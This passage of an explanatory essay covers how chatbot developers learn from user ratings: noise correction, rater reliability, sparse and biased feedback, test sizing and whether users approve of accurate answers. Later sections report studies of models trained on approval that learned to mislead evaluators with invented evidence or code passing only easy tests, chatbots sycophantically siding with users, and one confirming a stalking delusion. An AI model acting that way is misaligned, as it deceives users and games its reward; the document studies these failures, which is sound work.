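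In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) investigated whether more reliable ratings would work better. They had 16 students fluent in German and English rate 800 translations from TED talks on a five-point scale, with some translations repeated. Agreement between students was only 0.23. It was about the same, at 0.24, in another group that compared pairs of translations.

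Some of the disagreement arose because students used the scale differently. If one student marks three translations 3, 4 and 5 and another marks them 1, 2 and 3, they agree completely about which are better and by how much. Subtracting each student's average and dividing by the spread of their marks removes this difference and raised agreement to 0.28. Keeping only the eight most self-consistent students raised it to 0.51.

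A reward model trained on these 800 translations improved BLEU by more than a point, whereas direct training on 148,000 stars had produced no improvement. The tasks were different, but the contrast suggests that a few careful ratings can be more useful than many careless ones. Standardising the marks requires several ratings from each person and assumes that everyone saw answers of similar quality. If a user saw only bad answers and accurately gave them all one star, standardising would make those answers look average.

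### Differences of taste

Some disagreement between users reflects different preferences rather than error. Suppose people ask a chatbot how to cope with a bereavement, and 60% prefer practical advice while 40% prefer comfort. A reward model trained on their pooled ratings will score practical advice higher, and a policy trained hard on that reward will give it to everyone. The pooled score also doesn't show whether 40% of people firmly want comfort or everyone is nearly indifferent, because both can produce a 60–40 vote.

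Correcting for noise would make this worse. If the developer mistook the votes of the 40% who wanted comfort for flipped votes and set ε to 0.4, the corrected share for practical advice would be (0.6 − 0.4)/0.2 = 100%, and the corrected data would no longer show that anyone wanted comfort.

People may also understand the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one person and emotionally supportive to another. Repeat ratings would not reveal this, since each person could be perfectly consistent with themselves.

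Votes can also split almost evenly without being random. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people preferred answers that used personal details from their memories 39% of the time, preferred answers that did not 42% of the time, and otherwise called it a tie. Yet a reward model that checked for things like unwarranted personal assumptions correctly predicted new people's clear preferences 73% of the time, compared with 60% for a model judge.

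A developer could preserve differences of taste by fitting a reward model to each user, but most users leave too few ratings. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) required at least five comparisons from each person. After further filtering, only 131 users remained from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots.

### Adding a few clean labels

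Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, drop the assumption of a single flip rate. Their method uses positive or negative ratings of single answers, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down, and estimates two error rates for each answer. One rate, μ, is the chance that a deserved thumbs-up comes out as a thumbs-down, and the other, ν, is the chance of the reverse. The approval an answer deserves is then:

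(observed approval − ν) / (1 − μ − ν)

In the flattery example, the honest answer has μ = 0.25 and ν = 0, so the formula corrects its approval from 60% to 80%. The flattering answer has μ = 0 and ν = 0.5, so its approval falls from 70% to 40%. Knowing both rates for each answer therefore makes it possible to correct the ranking that a single ε made worse.

To estimate these rates, the developer needs a small set of labels known to be right. Pan and colleagues used 5% of their data. A small neural network estimates μ and ν for each noisy rating, and the formula gives the likely true label. The method then pairs these recovered labels with the clean ones so that the total difference is as small as possible, a technique called optimal transport. A pair's difference is larger if the answers differ in meaning or the labels disagree. Training the network to reduce the total difference makes the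 recovered labels resemble clean labels for similar answers.

The reward model trains on a corrected penalty. For a thumbs-up, it is:

[(1 − ν)L − μL′] / (1 − μ − ν)

For a thumbs-down, μ and ν swap places. If both equal ε, this is the same as Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' formula.

On a safety dataset, an uncorrected reward model explained 65% of the variation in the true labels. Correcting with a single error rate raised this to 69%, and CleanRM raised it to 80%. The best method that used no clean labels, from *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), reached 77%. Better reward models also led to safer policies. One small language model scored 0.79 on HarmBench, a safety test, after training with CleanRM and 0.67 after training with the uncorrected reward.

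Pan and colleagues simulated the errors, though they varied the error rate from answer to answer. With real users, the clean labels would have to come from people who had checked the facts, and some of those labels would have to be for flattering answers. Otherwise the method would have no basis for detecting errors in the ratings of those answers.

CleanRM also assumes that every answer has one true label. As an example of noise, Pan and colleagues describe annotators who prefer an empathetic answer when the "true preference" is for practical help. If those annotators want something different, as in the bereavement example, CleanRM will remove a real preference.

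### Careless and hostile raters

Other methods judge the people who rate. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a way to find careless users in side-by-side comparisons like those in ChatGPT. One answer comes from a stronger model and the other from a weaker one. Attentive users should choose the stronger model's answer more often than not, while careless ones will choose it half the time. If m is the stronger model's win rate among attentive users and η is a user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1, the user picks the stronger model with probability:

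1/2 + η(m − 1/2)

For example, if m is 70%, a user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time has an attentiveness of 0.5. An algorithm estimates each user's attentiveness using its current estimate for the whole population, then updates the population estimate and repeats. The developer then trains only on the attentive users' votes.

We can't estimate m from the votes alone. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive with m at 60%, or barely attentive (η = 0.2) with m at 100%. Cai and Li suggest estimating m by having experts judge a few dozen examples. In their main analysis they assume that m is the same for every user, so a user who sincerely prefers the weaker model's shorter answers would look careless. The method also needs many votes from each user. With only five votes each, about 19% of users who click at random would pick the stronger model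 at least four times.

Some raters are hostile, like the user in Hillel and colleagues' experiment who planted false claims. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, add a trust value α for each rater to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(r_A − r_B)))

Training tends to make a rater's α positive if they are reliable, close to zero if they choose at random, and negative if they consistently choose the worse option. A negative α reverses the rater's votes, so even someone who deliberately chooses the worse option provides useful information.

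But changing the sign of every score and every α leaves all the probabilities the same, so the votes alone don't determine which side is hostile. The method relies on most raters being reliable. When they were, it identified the right side in about 99% of synthetic tests. Hosseini and colleagues also tested it on simulated control tasks, where the right answer was known. If most users of a chatbot preferred flattery, the method could classify the honest minority as hostile and reverse their votes.

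In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) estimate each annotator's reliability from several people's votes on the same pair of answers. Their method gives a 3–2 vote less weight than a 5–0 vote, but always at least half as much. It assumes an underlying true preference for each pair, which they describe as a statistical summary rather than an objectively correct answer. The method suits annotators better than users because users normally see only the answers to their own questions.

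### Telling noise from bias

Accuracy on held-out votes, the usual check on a reward model, is a poor guide. When Wu reversed 10% of votes at random, accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points. Reversing about 16% of votes halved the gap between scores in the smaller of two reward models, and reversing about 33% halved it in the larger. If the held-out votes also favour flattery, a reward model will gain accuracy by learning to favour it.

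A better test compares users' average ratings with answers whose quality someone has checked, and sees what happens as ratings accumulate. If b is the bias and s² is the variance of a single rating, the average squared error after n independent ratings is:

b² + s²/n

If an answer deserves 70% approval and gets it on average, its measured approval is typically off by about 14 points after 10 ratings, 5 after 100 and 1 after 1,000. If a flattering answer deserves 40% but gets 70% on average, its measured approval is typically off by 33 points after 10 ratings and still by 30 after 1,000. More ratings reduce the noise in both measurements but leave the 30-point bias in the second.

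A chatbot's answer usually has only one reader, so the developer would have to average ratings over many answers of the same type. To measure the effect of flattery, the developer could write two versions of each answer with the same facts and advice, one flattering and one not, and show each user one at random. If the flattering versions get higher ratings, the difference measures how much flattery alone raises them. Asking some people to rate the same answer again a few days later would give a separate estimate of the noise. The developer should choose these people at random, because those who volunteer ratings may not be typical.

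## What judgement costs when few users give ratings

Most people who use a chatbot never rate its answers. Users of Meta's chatbot leave a heart on about one message in a thousand. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) followed 372 regular users of a coding assistant inside Google for nine weeks. The users pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. In *UXBench*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found 65 dislikes in 40,000 sessions with a popular Chinese assistant, even though these users had volunteered to share their conversations.

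People have little reason to press the button, because it doesn't help them finish what they are doing. Nam and colleagues attribute the low rate to users' unwillingness to interrupt their work. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

### How large an A/B test has to be

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new version of a chatbot earns more hearts than the old one. The number of responses needed from each version is roughly:

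n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² · p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the current rate of hearts and d is the smallest change worth detecting. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of size d. If p is 0.1% and the developer wants to detect a relative change of 5%, then d is 0.005 percentage points and n is about 6.3 million. The result then depends on the difference between about 6,300 hearts and 6,600.

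| Reaction | Rate | Needed from each version to detect a 5% relative change |
|---|---|---|
| Heart, Meta's chatbot | 0.1% of messages | 6.3 million messages |
| Dislike, Chinese assistant | 0.16% of sessions | 3.9 million sessions |
| Thumb, Google's coding assistant | 0.6% of turns | 1.0 million turns |
| Thumb, Google's coding assistant | 2% of conversations | 310,000 conversations |

Unlike Meta, most developers can't collect millions of messages quickly. Ten thousand users working at the pace of the engineers in Nam and colleagues' sample would take more than four months to produce the two million turns needed for a test at Google. Detecting a change half as large would take four times as long.

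Han and colleagues based their calculations on a million prompts for each version of Meta's chatbot, enough to reliably detect a relative change of about 12.5%. The version with the smaller weight on hearts received 9.7% more hearts than the baseline, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.7% to 18.7%, so the true gain could have been almost nothing.

Even that interval is probably too narrow. Han and colleagues treated every prompt as independent, but they had assigned users rather than individual prompts to versions, and some users give hearts much more freely than others. If each user sent 20 prompts and the correlation between one person's reactions was 0.05, the test would need almost twice as many prompts for the same precision (1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95).

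### Training a reward model on rare reactions

A reward model learns mainly from the hearts, however many other messages there are. *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* (2020) shows this for logistic regression, a simple statistical model that turns scores into probabilities with the same formula as a yes/no reward model. The amount of information grows with the number of rare cases, not the size of the dataset. Discarding most of the common cases may not reduce accuracy at all, and adding copies of the rare ones may make the estimates worse.

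Developers therefore often rebalance the data. Meta's training set had 100,000 messages with hearts and 900,000 without. At a rate of 0.1%, 100,000 hearts come from about 100 million messages, so this is like keeping one in 111 of the messages without hearts. The model then sees a world in which hearts are common, and its predicted probabilities are too high. If q is the model's prediction and s is the share of messages without hearts that the developer kept, the true probability is:

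p = sq / (sq + 1 − q)

With s = 1/111, a prediction of 10% corresponds to a true probability of 0.1%, and a prediction of 50% to 0.9%. Meta's reward model predicted an average heart rate of 2.2% for the baseline chatbot's responses, about 22 times the real rate. Its relative predictions were much more accurate. It predicted 33% more hearts for the version with the larger weight on hearts, and that version received 28% more.

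The correction never changes which of two responses scores higher, so rebalancing does little harm if the developer only wants a ranking. But developers usually add the prediction to other rewards, so the size of the gap between scores matters too. For two responses with true probabilities of 0.1% and 0.9%, the predictions are 40 percentage points apart when hearts make up 10% of the training data, but only about 7 points apart when they make up 1%. Changing the training mix therefore changes how much hearts count in the total reward, and a developer who doesn't adjust the weight on hearts to compensate will get a different chatbot.

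The formula assumes that the developer dropped messages at random. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) tested a correction of this kind on SMOTE, which creates new rare examples by blending real ones. The average gap between predicted and actual probabilities was 0.090 before the correction and 0.096 after it. Refitting the predictions to real outcomes reduced the gap to 0.026 but made the ranking slightly worse. A developer who had a language model write extra "hearted" responses would probably need to refit the predictions too.

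### Satisfied users who say nothing

When few users leave ratings, the ratings are expensive to collect, and they are also biased because the people who leave them aren't typical. Suppose 80% of a chatbot's users are satisfied with its responses, but satisfied users rate one response in 500 and dissatisfied users rate one in 100. A million responses would then produce 1,600 positive ratings and 2,000 negative ones, so only about 44% of ratings would be positive.

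The distortion can also change when the product does. If a new version has a warmer tone that leads satisfied users to rate once in 400 times, positive ratings rise to 2,000 and make up 50% of all ratings. The developer would see an improvement, although the number of satisfied users hasn't changed.

If the developer knows each person's chance of leaving a rating, a simple correction is inverse-probability weighting, which counts each rating from a person who rates with probability c as 1/c ratings. That person then counts c × 1/c = 1 time on average, the same as everyone else. In the example, each of the 1,600 positive ratings counts 500 times and each of the 2,000 negative ones counts 100 times, which gives 800,000 positive and 200,000 negative, or 80% positive. To train a reward model this way, the developer multiplies the penalty for each example by its weight, 1/c.

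The ratings don't reveal how likely satisfied and dissatisfied users are to rate. The same 1,600 positive and 2,000 negative ratings would appear if only 44% of users were satisfied and everyone rated once in 278 times. If satisfied users actually rate once in 500 times, a developer who guessed once in 250 would estimate satisfaction at 67%, and one who guessed once in 1,000 would estimate it at 89%. More ratings would not correct either mistake, and no weighting can recover the opinions of people who never rate.

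### What search engines learned from clicks

Search engines have a similar problem, because people mostly click on results near the top, whether or not those are the best. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) assumes that a result's click rate is the chance that a user looks at its position multiplied by the chance that a user who looks will click. Moving a result changes only the chance that users look at it. Under this assumption, if the same result gets 20 clicks per hundred searches in first place and 5 in tenth, users look at tenth place a quarter as often as first.

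For seven days, the researchers ran this experiment on a live search engine for scientific articles, swapping the top result with one at a random position in the top 21. The least-viewed positions got about 12% as much attention as the top one, so a click there should count about eight times as much. The researchers then trained a new ranking system on three weeks of ordinary clicks, weighted this way. In live tests, it beat the engine's hand-made ranking on 87 searches and lost on 48. Against a system trained on unweighted clicks, it won on 95 and lost on 60. The other searches were ties.

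In simulations, the system trained on unweighted clicks hardly improved with more data, while the one trained on weighted clicks approached the quality of a system trained on complete expert labels. With little data, the unweighted system did better, because a few heavily weighted clicks can dominate a small dataset. Joachims and colleagues reduced this problem by setting a minimum on the estimated chances, which limits the weights. They found that overestimating small chances was tolerable but underestimating them could be harmful, so smaller weights are safer when a developer is unsure.

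Even for clicks, the chances are hard to measure. *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions* (2018) finds that swapping results is statistically inefficient. Some other methods need an accurate model of which results are relevant, which is as hard to build as the ranking system itself. The paper's method avoids both problems by comparing ordinary clicks from several ranking systems that put some of the same results in different positions.

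The problem is harder still for chatbots. A search engine can move a result from first place to tenth, but a chatbot's developer can't make randomly chosen users satisfied or dissatisfied to see how often they give a rating. The developer can find out what silent users think only by getting some of them to answer.

### Paying a small panel

*Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012) describes a 2006 study of Yahoo's LaunchCast radio service, where listeners could rate songs from one to five stars. Volunteers rated ten songs chosen at random, and the researchers compared these scores with the ratings people had left in ordinary use. High ratings were far more common among the latter.

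The researchers used 400 of the participants to estimate how a listener's chance of leaving a rating depended on what the rating would be.

| Stars the listener would give | Chance of leaving a rating |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% |
| 2 | 1.1% |
| 3 | 2.7% |
| 4 | 6.3% |
| 5 | 22.5% |

A five-star opinion was 16 times as likely to appear in the data as a one-star opinion, even though 78% of listeners said they very often rated songs they hated. The likely explanation is that LaunchCast adapted to people's tastes, so they seldom heard such songs. Selection can therefore come from what a system shows people as well as from what they choose to rate. Here it favoured positive ratings, the opposite of the chatbot example, so developers can't assume that selection always favours the same kind of rating.

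When Marlin and colleagues estimated these chances from a few thousand ratings of random songs and built them into a system for predicting ratings, its average error on random songs fell from 1.21 stars to 0.71. The system did much worse when it learned the chances from about 218,000 ratings that listeners had volunteered, because it tended to estimate nearly every missing rating as two stars.

The same method could work for a chatbot. A developer needs about 1,500 ratings of randomly chosen responses to estimate that 80% of users are satisfied, give or take two percentage points. At $1 to $10 each, those ratings would cost $1,500 to $15,000. If the product's logs contain positive ratings for 0.16% of all responses, the developer can divide 0.16% by 80% to get the missing figure, a one in 500 chance that a satisfied user leaves a positive rating. The developer can then use that chance to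 weight every ordinary rating.

Panel members should be ordinary users judging their own conversations, since outsiders may not know what the user wanted. They should also be a random sample, which is difficult to get. Yahoo's participants, for example, chose to click on a link, and the main analysis included only people who had already rated at least ten of the songs, so it left out listeners who never rate anything. The chance that a user gives a rating probably also differs by topic, as the rate of hearts at Meta does, so a developer who wants separate weights for tax questions and bedtime stories will need a larger panel.

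### Asking users more often

A cheaper option is to ask users for ratings while they use the chatbot. Suppose it asks a random 1% of users, and 15% of the satisfied ones and 25% of the dissatisfied ones answer. About 71% of the answers would be positive, much closer to the true 80% than the 44% from voluntary ratings. The developer also knows who was asked, so it can at least see when the response rate is low.

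Asking for ratings takes users' time and patience. A question that takes five seconds to answer takes 10,000 people about 14 hours in total, and some may leave in annoyance. A developer could measure this by comparing how often users return with and without seeing the question. If annoyed users leave before answering, their ratings will be missing, so the remaining ratings will look better as the product gets more annoying.

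Choosing between two answers takes users more effort than rating one, but the choices are easier to learn from. Using a public dataset of annotators' choices between two answers, Han and colleagues trained one reward model on the pairs and another on single answers, labeled good if the annotator had chosen them and bad otherwise. The model trained on pairs was about 3% more accurate at predicting choices, though the gap became marginal beyond 100,000 examples. This probably understates the benefit for real products, because the annotators had seen both answers before giving the labels, while a user who gives a thumbs-up to a single answer has nothing to compare it with.

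Search engines can get comparisons without asking users for them. Joachims and colleagues tested their rankings by interleaving, which merges the results of two systems into one list and checks which system's results people click. They needed only 218 searches to show that their system beat the original, and 257 to show that it beat the unweighted one. An image generator could do something similar by mixing pictures from two models, but a chatbot that gives only one answer can't.

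### Choosing which questions to ask

If users will make few choices, a developer can ask only for the more useful ones. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, Ji, He and Gu (2024) did this and matched the results of standard preference training with about half as many human labels.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gain at Google DeepMind. The system it describes generates sixteen responses to each prompt. A hundred small neural networks attached to the reward model predict which response in each pair a person would prefer, and the system requests feedback on the pair where their predictions vary most.

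This is different from asking about close calls. If all the networks predict that 50% of people would choose response A, they agree that the choice is close, and the system has little to learn from another vote. If half of them predict 10% and the other half 90%, a few votes will show which half is wrong. For a prompt asking whether a comment about water in food was positive or negative, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

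With fewer than 20,000 choices, the method matched standard training on 200,000, a more than tenfold gain. Earlier methods had achieved gains of two to five times. At a dollar per choice, the new method would save about $180,000. Part of its gain came from updating the model continuously as choices arrived, which doesn't require carefully chosen questions. Asghari and colleagues also project that a million choices would match a billion under the standard method, but the projection extends a fitted curve well beyond their data.

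The choices in this experiment came from a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro rather than from people, so the experiment doesn't account for users who skip a question or close the window. The method also has to generate sixteen responses when two would be enough, and it might show live users odd responses because its predictions about them are uncertain. Since the chosen pairs are unusual by design, the developer would need a separate random sample to measure the product's quality.

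A new product may have too few user reactions to learn from. Sun, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Over Clicks*, faced this problem with an Alibaba shopping assistant that suggests questions for customers to click on. An earlier system had learned what people click from more than 20 million records. Sun and colleagues first trained their model on about 6,000 examples with clicks, then used an AI judge to score its suggestions on whether the assistant could answer them, whether they were factual and whether they moved the conversation forward.

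They concentrated further training on the customers' messages for which the suggestions varied most in quality. This raised the share of messages with entirely acceptable suggestions to 86.1%, from 81.6% with training on all the messages without clicks. In a live test, customers placed 8.5% more orders than with a simpler version of the training. Clicks were now used to check the result instead of as the main reward, which fits the small number available.

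### When users stop rating

The chance that a user leaves a rating can also change over time. *Cobot* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2001) describes an early example from LambdaMOO, a text-based online world where people chatted in virtual rooms. Every few minutes, a software agent called Cobot chose one of nine actions, such as introducing two people, starting a word game or staying silent. Users could type commands to reward or punish it, and hugs and spanks also counted a little.

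Over five months in 2000, Cobot took 63,123 actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments, about one for every 20 actions. Of the 254 users who gave them, 218 gave 20 or fewer, and one gave 594, nearly a fifth of the total. Isbell and colleagues had expected a few enthusiasts to dominate, so Cobot learned each user's preferences separately and combined only those of the people in the room. The most active trainer liked a word game called a roll call, and Cobot learned to choose it for that person 99% of the time.

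Cobot's average reward nevertheless fell. Isbell and colleagues suggest that people got tired of actions they had once enjoyed and that satisfied users saw no need to keep giving rewards. In support of the second explanation, two of the most dedicated trainers gave less feedback as the experiment went on, although Cobot had learned what they liked.

A chatbot's developer could easily misread such a decline. If satisfied users in the earlier example went from rating once in 500 times to once in 1,000, the share of positive ratings would drop from 44% to 29% with no change in satisfaction. Comparing two versions over the same weeks avoids some of this error, but the new version may still get better ratings because it is new.

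### Judging a whole job

The shortage of ratings could ease for long agent tasks because users have to decide what to do with the finished work, although Jackson and colleagues expect users to judge these tasks less often. If users accept 70% of an agent's jobs and nearly always accept or reject the result, a developer needs only about 2,700 jobs per version to detect a 5% relative change, compared with 6.3 million messages for hearts. There is also much less selection, though people who abandon a job halfway may leave no verdict. Others may accept work they haven't read.

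It is hard to tell from users' verdicts what went wrong. Suppose a job has 100 steps, each of which independently succeeds 99.5% of the time, and one failure ruins the result. About 61% of jobs will succeed. Making one step perfect raises this by only 0.3 percentage points, and detecting that improvement from users' verdicts would take about 400,000 jobs per version. Testing that step by itself would take far fewer runs, since 600 would give a 95% chance of seeing it fail at least once.

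## Do users approve of what is accurate and good for them?

Even if every user rated every answer, the ratings would be a poor reward if users approved of the wrong things. A user may approve of a false answer because they believe it, or of a conversation that leaves them worse off even if nothing in it was false. Researchers can test how well people judge accuracy by using questions with known answers. Effects on welfare are harder to test because someone has to decide what is good for the user.

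### Telling right answers from wrong ones

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 Americans a series of questions, each with a language model's answer and usually an explanation. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from school to professional level, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The models were right on 50% to 63% of the questions.

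One measure of people's judgement is calibration error. It groups estimates into bands by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

Σ (n_m / N) · |confidence_m − accuracy_m|

Here n_m is the number of estimates in band m and N is the total. The other measure, discrimination, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1.

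Suppose someone is 90% sure of 50 answers, of which 30 are right, and 50% sure of another 50, of which 20 are right. Her confidence exceeds her accuracy by 30 points in the first group and 10 in the second, so her average calibration error is 20 points. Her discrimination is 0.60, counting ties as half. If she lowered every estimate by 20 points, her calibration error would halve but her discrimination would stay the same. Discrimination matters more for training, because adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change which answers score higher.

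People who saw the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.60 on discrimination, the ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The probabilities that the models assigned to their answers scored much higher, at 0.75 to 0.78, so the explanations left out information about likely errors that was available in the models.

Collecting more ratings wouldn't make up for this, because people's errors weren't random. In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and how sure the model sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure".

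People also trusted answers more when the model sounded sure. This is reasonable if the model sounds sure only when it is likely to be right. When the researchers kept only the estimates for which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, calibration and discrimination improved. But a model rewarded for approval would earn more reward by always sounding sure, and users would then lose a cue that had helped them judge which answers to trust.

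Most participants knew little about the subjects of the multiple-choice questions. Their own answers matched the model's 82% of the time. When they disagreed, the participants were right 33% of the time and the model 39%.

### Do stronger models help?

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports a similar test with DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. The problems came from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow an explanation but usually couldn't solve the problem. Each judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

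The table shows how often people accepted right and wrong answers, calculated from the accuracy figures in the paper. Each row is a separate group of 25 people.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 75% | 58% |
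| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments on both sides help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures support this only weakly. Full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by 15 percentage points and of wrong answers by 2, so it seems to have informed people somewhat. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgements, so a difference of less than about 14 points could easily be chance. The clearer finding is that no group judged well, since each was right between 54% and 60% of the time.

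The researchers deliberately made half of the answers wrong. Today's models are right more often on most questions, but that does not make users' ratings more informative. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time and users accept 76% of right answers and 55% of wrong ones, as the group that saw full reasoning did. About 3.7% of the answers they accept would be wrong, compared with 5% of all answers, so their approval would help very little in identifying wrong answers.

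Citations can mislead people, as length can. *Search Arena* (2025) analysed people's votes between answers from models that search the web. Citations that supported a claim made an answer more likely to win (a coefficient of 0.29, where 0 is no effect), but irrelevant citations had almost the same effect (0.27). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. Most voters probably didn't open the links.

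People did better on questions about scientific literature. In *SciArena* (2025), voters favoured answers with supporting citations and marked down those with irrelevant ones. They also favoured long answers less than voters in Search Arena did (a length coefficient of 0.14, compared with 0.33). *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that human judges of research answers preferred fewer citations from a wider range of sources, and marked answers down when citations in the text did not match the reference list. Such readers seem to check at least some of what they are told.

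Participants in *But it sounded confident* largely agreed with a chatbot's accurate medical advice. They were very sceptical of inaccurate advice in some scenarios, but many agreed with it in others.

### Training models on human judgement

If people judge an answer partly by how convincing it sounds, training on their judgement might make models more convincing without making them more accurate. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this with two small models. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs.

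For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and one on votes from Chatbot Arena. They rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests, because programmers in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. Paid evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training. They had three minutes for each question, with the passage in front of them, and ten minutes for each program.

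| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The outputs were barely more accurate after training. The question-answering model had learned to invent more convincing evidence, such as statistics. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read. In one example, its program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the official ones. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the evaluator's first test.

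This evidence that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people is weaker than it first looked. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code, and their paper, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reports serious problems with the question-answering experiment. During training, the software cut the passages so short that about 87% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward model received none of the passage. The policy could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, and could gain reward only by sounding convincing.

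Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full passages and used a newer policy model that could read them. With the Chatbot Arena reward, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They did not test the other two rewards in this way or repeat the human evaluation.

*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen's team. They argue that hiding the passage from the reward model is realistic because people with limited time can't check a long document either. This is true of many users, who ask for a summary because they haven't read the report, but it is a poor reason to cut the policy's own copy, since a chatbot can usually read the whole file.

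The experiment still shows that people accept more wrong answers from a model that has learned to sound convincing, but no longer that competent training on annotators' judgements will produce such a model. Even the critics expect user feedback to be riskier than annotators' feedback, and they say user feedback has already led to misleading behaviour in deployed products.

### Which conversations do Claude's users like?

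Accuracy is only part of what matters to someone asking whether to leave a partner. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, examines such conversations. It defines a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A transcript rarely reveals someone's values, so the researchers looked for potential rather than actual disempowerment.

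The study used 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed those with no obvious relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those where the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of potential disempowerment. On a test set, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale.

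A chatbot creates severe potential for false beliefs when it responds "CONFIRMED" to a user's suspicion that relatives or intelligence agencies are stalking them. A user who regularly asks a chatbot whether they are a good person has moderate potential to adopt its values. Someone who sends a partner dozens of messages written entirely by Claude may be acting in ways that don't reflect their own values.

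Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, potential for false beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development.

The researchers also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment had a higher share of thumbs-up than the overall baseline. The pattern held for all three kinds of disempowerment and was similar across topics, so it wasn't just that people rate conversations about relationships more generously.

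The comparison doesn't show that the worrying behaviour caused the approval, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply, and only some users chose to give ratings. But if users had noticed and disliked this behaviour, the flagged conversations would probably have had fewer thumbs-up than average.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies, such as requests to confirm a dubious belief, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. They then took increasingly large samples of the responses to each prompt and picked the one that the preference model scored highest in each sample. Using a larger sample is a simple way to imitate stronger training, because the chosen response tends to score higher.

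The share of disempowering responses hardly changed as the samples grew. The preference model therefore didn't encourage this behaviour as much as users' thumbs-up might have, but it didn't discourage it either. The model that graded the responses was also unreliable. It sometimes rated identical advice differently because one response added a phrase such as "but you know best".

### Siding with the user

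Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence of cause and effect in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first used three collections of prompts to measure how often 11 models endorsed something a user had done or planned to do.

When users asked for general advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' average was 48 percentage points higher. The models were also tested on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged all the posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time. Given statements about harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the action 47% of the time.

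The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute like those on Reddit and read a reply that either supported or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Half got a chatbot that sided with them about as often as leading products did, and the rest got one that didn't.

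| Effect of a supportive reply, compared with a critical one | Imagined disputes | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
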